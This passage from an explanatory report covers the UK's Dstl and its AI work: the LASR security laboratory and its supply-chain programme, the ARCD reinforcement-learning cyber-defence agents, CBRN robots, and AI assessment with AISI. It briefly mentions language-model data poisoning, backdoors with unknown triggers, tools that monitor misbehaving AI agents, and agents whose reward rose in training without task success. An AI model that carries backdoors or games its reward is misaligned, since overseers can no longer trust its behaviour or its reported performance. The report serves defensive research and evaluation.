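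There were doubts about the need for a separate body. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, a trade-press report on the launch, said that AISI seemed to cover much of the same ground. Plexal's *Exploring the future of AI security as LASR Lates launches in London* describes LASR's first public evening in January 2025, where Peter Garraghan of the security company Mindgard said that most of the problems he saw day to day came from badly built software. Josh Collyer of the Turing agreed that hype made AI security seem scarier than it is, and that conventional security can deal with some of the threats. But he pointed out that engineers can test and install a patch for ordinary software, whereas patching a neural network is a complex problem. Research on patching neural networks is easier to justify than research on threats that existing tools can handle.

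### What LASR has produced

LASR's most visible output is its work with companies. The first programme, LASR Validate, began in early 2025 and gave six small firms six weeks to propose and test a security product. The firms listed in Plexal's *LASR Validate begins* include Aeris-UK, which has a simulation tool for analysing weaknesses in systems, and Fendr, which tries to stop staff leaking sensitive data into AI tools. LASR's account of Validate says the programme demonstrated the value of such support, but reports no test results, sales or contracts.

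A second programme dealt with the AI supply chain, and so with the buyer who never sees the training data. Plexal's *AI Supply Chain Security*, the call for applicants, asked for ways to verify where a model came from, detect tampering and monitor models on small devices such as sensors and drones. The programme ran from 23 February to 17 April 2026. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* names the three firms chosen:

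- Mind Foundry, an Oxford spin-out that turns sensor data into information for defence and security users.
- Secure Agentics, which monitors AI agents and intervenes when they behave in unintended ways.
- Tikos Technologies, which traces activity inside a model to find weaknesses.

The firms had funding, mentors from the network equipment company Cisco, and a test harness for demonstrating their tools. Eight weeks might be enough to show that a tool finds a backdoor planted by the organisers, but it is much harder to find an enemy's backdoor with an unknown trigger.

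The catalytic model has attracted at least one large company, Cisco, which sponsored the programme with the government. Plexal does not say how much Cisco paid, so it is unclear whether industry is adding substantially to the £8.22 million. LASR also lists calls on the security of AI agents and of AI infrastructure, both with deadlines in early March 2026.

It is safer to describe the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues as work by LASR's partners than as a result of LASR. The study appeared eleven months after LASR's launch, and AISI, the Turing and Oxford are all LASR partners, but Souly and colleagues thank "His Majesty's Government" for its support without mentioning LASR. None of the study's authors gives Dstl as an affiliation.

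### Where Dstl fits in

LASR's launch announcement named Dstl as one of ten partners. Markson (2024), in *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, and Plexal gave the same list that day.

Later descriptions are less specific. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* lists the public bodies together as "HM Government". Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security* and the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* both name the Foreign Office, the science ministry and "intelligence agencies", which does not describe Dstl. The partner list in the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* also omits Dstl, but it omits AISI too, so an omission is weak evidence that a body has left.

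The funding and the people involved don't show Dstl's part in LASR any more clearly. The initial funding came from the Integrated Security Fund, not Dstl's budget. Plexal's reports of LASR's first two events quote people from Oxford, the Turing, Queen's Belfast and industry, but nobody from Dstl. The supply-chain call covers backdoors, untrustworthy data and monitoring in use, all of which Dstl raised in 2021, but these are standard concerns in the field. The call is also about critical national infrastructure, such as power and water, rather than weapons.

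Dstl may set classified problems for LASR's researchers, test their tools or only attend the meetings. A line in a paper would be enough to show its role. The acknowledgements in the 2021 study of classifiers, for example, name the Dstl project that helped to fund it.

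## How does Dstl use AI in cyber, chemical and biological defence?

Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) ran from 2021 to 2025 and aimed to develop military networks that defend and repair themselves. A warship or convoy may have no cyber specialist, so software would have to decide how to respond to an alert. Dstl's role in ARCD is much easier to trace than its role in LASR because Dstl funded the programme and its contractors published much of the work.

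Dstl split the programme into two tracks, as QinetiQ explains. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, led development of the defensive software agents, while QinetiQ built the test environments and evaluated the agents. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, written as the programme was ending, reports more than 100 tasks and over £20 million of research, an average of roughly £200,000 a task. Dstl gave Frazer-Nash a firm-price contract, and Frazer-Nash hired companies and universities to work on the programme.

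More than 50 of the tasks were small, risky projects, and the newsletter reports that some had disappointing results. One team could scan computers remotely for weaknesses but ran out of time to finish the repairs. Another built an explainable model to detect malicious insiders, but it performed poorly.

Dstl also contributed directly. It had its own learning attacker, Automatic Jack, and supplied ship and drone systems for trials.

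### Training a defender by trial and error

Automated response software usually follows rules written by experts. Training a model on past examples is difficult because most cyber security datasets cover how to detect attacks rather than how to respond to them. Many ARCD teams therefore used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time.

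Suppose a patrol ship has five computers: two laptops, a message server, a navigation display and a controller for the cooling pumps. On each turn, the defender sees which computers have raised alerts. Some alerts are false, and some intrusions trigger no alert. The defender can wait, inspect a computer, delete malicious software, restore a computer from a clean copy or set up a decoy.

The reward falls by one point per turn for each computer the intruder controls and each computer out of service. The penalty is two points when the cooling controller is out of service, because the ship needs it more. Suppose the message server raises an alert with 20 turns left. Restoring the server would remove the intruder at once but put the server out of service for five turns, which would reduce the reward by 5 points. Ignoring a real intruder would lose 20 points, even if the infection never spread.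 Restoring is therefore better if the alert has more than a 25 per cent chance of being real. For the cooling controller, restoring would lose 10 points, so the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

The agent learns these thresholds itself. It starts by acting more or less at random, and training over thousands of simulated attacks makes the more rewarding actions more likely. A common training method in ARCD was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each round of training can change the agent's behaviour.

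The agent's behaviour depends heavily on how it is scored. If the designers forgot to deduct points for interruptions, it would learn to restore everything at the first alert. Cambridge Consultants avoided some of this guesswork by scoring the defence of a military convoy on its results. A vehicle earned five points for arriving on time with its cargo, four for arriving late with it, two for arriving without it, and none for failing to arrive. Scoring results is closer to what a commander wants, but it makes learning harder because the agent must work out which of its many earlier decisions mattered.

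### PrimAITE, the training simulator

Agents train in simulation because they cannot practise thousands of attacks on a working warship. Dstl's main simulator for this was PrimAITE (Primary-level AI Training Environment), which a team led by QinetiQ designed. It models a network's connections, traffic, operating systems and services, and is fast enough for long training runs.

QinetiQ and Dstl released PrimAITE as open-source software in February 2024. Craig Murphy, Dstl's technical lead for ARCD, said more than 20 projects were using it, some of them with international partners.

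One user, Decision Lab, had to make significant changes to PrimAITE, including adding an attacker that behaved more randomly. Decision Lab's analysis tool also identified agents whose average reward kept rising in training although they were not learning to complete their task, so a rising reward is weak evidence that a defending agent works.

### What the agents could do by 2024

ARCD researchers from 11 organisations presented the programme's most mature work at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, in August 2024. Their main finding was that reinforcement learning can defend realistic networks, at least small ones.

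In a simple attack in PrimAITE, a PPO agent always beat a defender that acted at random. It beat a rules-based defender in about half of cases. The team had developed those rules with an expert who had more than ten years' experience. The agent also coped with a mistake in the network's configuration that the rules did not cover. When the researchers added new defensive actions, the agent quickly reached near-perfect performance, whereas adapting the rules would have taken too much effort.

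A second project simulated the system that controls a ship's propulsion and chilled water. Single agents rarely won, but teams of agents developed winning strategies more than 95 per cent of the time, even when they saw only 75 per cent of the alerts. The agents also settled into different roles, with one containing infections and another removing them.

The most realistic test involved a "cyber first aid" agent for people without specialist training. The security company Exalens ran it on physical equipment, including servers, laptops, sensors and a small robot, during a real attack. The agent blocked the connections the attacker was using, and the researchers judged its responses comparable to a human defender's, citing three examples but giving no success rate.

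The main limitation was network size. The largest network that a trained agent had successfully defended had about twenty machines, and real networks can have thousands. Agents trained with another method on networks of nine machines won 88.4 per cent of the time on networks of 50, a more encouraging early result that the researchers said needed confirmation.

### Exploitability, and what a negative score means

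A defender that does well against the attackers it trained with can still do badly against a new one. *AI vs. AI*, a 2024 poster by Miles, describes how BAE Systems tried to reduce this weakness. The company trained successive generations of attackers and defenders and recorded the payoffs when they competed. It used those payoffs to calculate a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of strategies for each side such that neither can gain by switching to another of the trained strategies. The result is a weighted team of defenders, which is harder for an attacker to prepare for than a single defender.

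Miles measured the improvement by exploitability, which is the extra payoff an attacker gains by switching from its current tactics to the best response a search can find. If the current tactics score 20 points and the search finds an attack that scores 50, exploitability is 30.

In CAGE Challenge 2, a public cyber-defence contest, BAE's training cut exploitability from 39.52 to -12.50. In PrimAITE, it fell 81 per cent, from 0.01938 to 0.0036, so the attacker could still gain a little by switching strategy. The sizes of these figures are not comparable because the two environments score attacks differently.

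The negative score means only that this search found no attack better than the attacker's current tactics. The poster overstates this by calling the score "red unable to win", where red is the attacker. True exploitability cannot fall below zero, because an attacker can always keep its current tactics. If those tactics earn 20 points and the best alternative the search finds earns 7.5, the calculated exploitability is -12.5, but a sensible attacker would carry on earning 20. A longer search, a different algorithm or a skilled person might still find a better attack.

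Testing the agents against a human attacker would be a useful check. According to Frazer-Nash's newsletter, Accenture was going to carry out ARCD's first human red-teaming exercise, against an agent from another contractor, Trustworthy AI.

### The blueprint for testing cyber agents

QinetiQ also developed Dstl's test and evaluation blueprint for cyber agents. The blueprint has six phases, which evaluators repeat as they identify risks, gather evidence and refine the agent. The evidence could go into the kind of assurance case Dstl recommends for AI in general.

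In the main demonstration, QinetiQ evaluated agents that Frazer-Nash, BMT and Applied Data Science Partners (ADSP) had trained to defend a simulated military communications network. The network had several types of user and two types of attacker. Evaluators judged the agents by whether users could still meet four mission objectives, a more meaningful measure for a commander than the number of infected machines.

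They compared the network's normal performance with its performance under attack, then measured how well the agent restored it. They also ran the agent when there was no attack, to see whether it did any harm. This last check is easy to neglect and can change whether the agent seems worth using. Suppose an agent raises the share of messages delivered from 60 to 85 per cent on days with an attack, but lowers it from 98 to 93 per cent on quiet days. If attacks come on fewer than one day in six, the agent loses more messages than it saves. A commander might still want it for the worst days, but should know that it loses messages on quiet ones.

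QinetiQ gives no scores for the agents. It was independent of the teams that trained them, though it also led the design of the simulator they trained in. It says the armed forces still need a framework for deciding when an agent is good enough to accept, and better ways for agents and human operators to work together.

### From simulation to real networks

QinetiQ's evaluators moved the best agent from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, a more realistic virtual network. This exposed differences in how the two environments were set up and showed that more varied training could make agents more robust. Trustworthy AI instead built a simulator to closely match its more realistic test network. According to Miles, training an agent in the simulator and then transferring it was more than 1,000 times faster than training in a real system.

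Two trials went further by using Dstl equipment. BMT and ADSP installed their agents on Dstl's replica of a Royal Navy ship-control system. Frazer-Nash said in its newsletter that it believed this was a world first, and by May 2025, in *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), it was stating this as fact. Exalens and Frazer-Nash put the first-aid agent on a Dstl drone system, and early field trials showed that the agent and the drone system worked together. This compatibility is necessary, but it does not show how often the agent would stop an attack.

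Real networks also gain and lose machines. Many agents cannot cope with this because their inputs and outputs match a particular set of machines, so a different network needs a different model and more training. Dudman and Bull (2025) offer a solution in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*. They work for Riskaware, an ARCD contractor, and say their research builds on defence-funded work, but do not present it as a Dstl project.

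The method turns the observed computer network into a graph, and a neural network condenses the graph into 70 numbers, however many machines there are. The agent then picks one of five general actions, such as restoring the most compromised machine. Ordinary code uses the alerts to identify that machine.

Dudman and Bull tested the method in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulation with five network segments. Four have up to 16 machines each and the fifth has up to 48. The scores are averages over 100 simulated missions, and a score closer to zero is better.

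| Defender | Average score | Improvement over no defence |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | -6,650 | 0% |
| Random actions | -5,150 | 23% |
| Standard PPO agents, one for each segment | -2,825 | 58% |
| New agents, one for each segment | -2,773 | 58% |
| One new agent, copied to every segment | -2,048 | 69% |

The new agents performed as well as the standard ones but acted 6 to 7 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for the standard agents. Acting less often means fewer interruptions on a working ship. Copying one agent to every segment gave the best result, perhaps because that agent had learned from all five segments.

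But Dudman and Bull tested that agent on the same five segments it had trained on. The number of active machines varied between missions, so the result shows that one model can handle networks of different sizes, but not how well it would defend a network it had never seen. Trustworthy AI's earlier work is better evidence on that point. It used GPT-4 to create 80 artificial networks and held back 20 for testing. Agents that had trained on more of the other networks did better on those 20.

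Dudman and Bull suggest trying their agent next as an adviser to human operators, on a realistic network with a real intrusion detector.

### What followed ARCD

Dstl awarded its next contract, for two years of work on Autonomous Defensive Cyber (ADC), to Frazer-Nash in July 2025, according to the company's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025). Despite its name, ADC is also meant to help people, and perhaps later people working with AI, understand what is on a network and what an attacker is doing there, which is known as situational awareness.

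ARCD had already produced tools of this kind. One from Riskaware identifies the most important machines from patterns in network traffic, and another predicts an attacker's next steps. Military cyber units had tried some of these tools or were planning to. These tools are easier to introduce than an autonomous defender because a person can ignore a bad prediction before it interrupts anything.

Dstl is still researching autonomous agents. Frazer-Nash's *AMLUCS 2025 agenda* (2025), the programme for a September conference, lists a talk by two Dstl researchers on building more capable attackers to train defenders.

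It is less clear whether Dstl has moved to agents that use large language models. *COHORT* (2026) states that reinforcement learning agents are opaque and hard to transfer to new environments, while language models bring general knowledge and can explain their actions in words. ARCD funded research in this area, including on whether language models could create decoy databases. By the end of the programme, ADSP's language-model agents, which had no special training for the task, had moved on to more complex environments. This shows that Dstl was interested in such agents before 2025, but not that it has since replaced reinforcement learning.

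Other bodies are also pursuing language models. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a joint research agreement with Dstl and its Canadian counterpart, and part-funded *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026). In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre has proposed Cyber Shield, in which the owners of critical national infrastructure would control pairs of AI agents that attack and defend it. The Record reported in 2026 that one of the plan's six core functions, fully autonomous repair of weaknesses, did not yet exist. ARCD trained similar pairs of agents, but this is not evidence that Dstl has a role in Cyber Shield.

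### Robots for chemical and biological hazards

Dstl's public work on AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) defence mostly involves robots that keep people away from danger. In a trial reported in April 2026, Dstl sent robotic and autonomous systems into an empty shopping unit to navigate the space, detect and sample contamination, and clean it up. Enclosed spaces are especially dangerous because they concentrate vapours. Defence Online reported that the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, which works with Dstl on recovery from CBRN incidents, funded the trial.

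A robot used to clean up contamination must be very reliable. If 20 surfaces in a shop are contaminated and the robot finds 95 per cent of them, it will typically miss one, which the public could then touch. False alarms are less serious in clean-up, where they mostly mean cleaning something twice, than for soldiers on the move, who may have to put on protective suits each time.

Earlier projects show more clearly how Dstl uses machine learning. *UK tests life-saving chemical detection robots and drones* describes Project Minerva, which the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office funded. Its robots could recognise and climb stairs, and one used a neural network to recognise hazard signs. In the follow-on project Servitus, a robot called Merlin used AI to recognise objects and search for chemical hazards, according to ASDNews' *State-of-the-art Robot Seeks Out Chemical Agents* (2021). *Dstl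 tests autonomous vehicle in hazardous materials survey* (Say, 2022) reports a five-week trial on Salisbury Plain of a vehicle that surveys land for chemical and radiological material. Dstl has also announced a robotic chemist for repetitive work in its high-hazard laboratories.

In Minerva and Servitus, AI helped robots understand and search their surroundings. Identifying a substance from sensor readings and predicting where a hazard will spread are different tasks, so the robot trials are weak evidence about how far Dstl uses machine learning for them.

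### Assessing frontier AI with AISI

Dstl's knowledge of these hazards is also useful for assessing AI built by others. In February 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the government announced that the institute would work with Dstl to assess the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Dstl probably contributes specialists who can tell whether a model's answer about a weapon or a cyber-attack would help someone or only sounds convincing.

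This is only a guess, because very little public information about the partnership is available. It does not establish which models, if any, the two bodies have assessed together, how many Dstl staff take part, or whether their findings have changed a developer's decision to release a model. Both were founding partners in LASR, but that does not show they have tested a model together.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, has criticised the arrangement. One concern is secrecy, because the public cannot judge an assessment it does not know about. AISI and Dstl could name the models they have tested and the broad type of risk without publishing the questions or answers.
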